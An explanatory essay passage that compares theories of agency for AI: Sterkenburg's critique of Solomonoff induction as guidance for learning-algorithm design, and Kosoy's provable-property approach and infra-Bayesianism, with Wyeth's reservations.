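Ngo now holds a view close to the realism he once criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency scale-free, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI, and vice versa. Wyeth isn't sure that one theory of agency applies in every context. Some researchers argue that any theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded agents as the bound grows. This requirement would constrain the form of such a theory, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

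### Advice for machine learning

Sterkenburg considers whether Solomonoff's "gold standard" can guide researchers who design learning algorithms. Any computable predictor can count as an approximation of the standard, so the important claim is that researchers ought to aim for it.

He finds this advice extremely weak. It leaves open which of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approximate and which approximations work better in the short term. All the approximations lose universal reliability, the property that made the ideal attractive. The advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

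Supporters would add that the ideal favors simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg replies that the proof of reliability uses only dominance. For example, suppose a designer moves a quarter of the total weight to one 1,000-bit program and reduces all other weights by a quarter. The mixture's regret bound against that program falls from 1,000 bits to 2, and the bound against every other program rises by only about 0.4 bits. The new mixture is just as universal, although it strongly favors a complicated hypothesis.

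Sterkenburg recommends accepting that every learning method suits some kinds of data better than others, and working out which data suit a given method. Li and Teng's results partly address his complaint about approximations, because the closer an approximation is to a specified mixture, the smaller the bound on its error. But a designer has to choose the mixture first, and that choice already favors some kinds of data. By Sterkenburg's standard, an ideal would succeed if it helped a designer choose between two programs that could actually run.

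### Properties that efficient algorithms can have

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy offers a way to keep exact guarantees without requiring an agent to resemble an incomputable ideal. In her approach, researchers state the properties a good agent should have, such as low regret across a class of environments, and then look for efficient algorithms that provably have them. Context tree weighting is one such algorithm for a narrow prediction problem.

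This approach avoids part of Ngo's original objection, because particular algorithms can have provable properties even if no short equation describes intelligence in general. The approach also makes assumptions explicit, as Sterkenburg recommends, since each theorem has to specify the environments it covers.

Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism extends this to worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely. A hypothesis can specify that every second symbol is 0 and leave the rest open, so the agent can learn this regularity without a full model of the source. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Suppose a bet wins 1 unit on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the hypothesis allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. The worst expected result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent declines. Wyeth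 worries that such agents may be too pessimistic. He also notes that the theory's learning guarantees seem to apply only to environments without traps, so it doesn't solve AIXI's problem in environments where one wrong action can do permanent damage.

A proof about an algorithm's behavior need not depend on the algorithm having an internal structure that people can understand, so in principle such proofs could cover a trained neural network. But someone would still have to prove that the particular network has the required property, and low error on a finite set of tests does not prove this.
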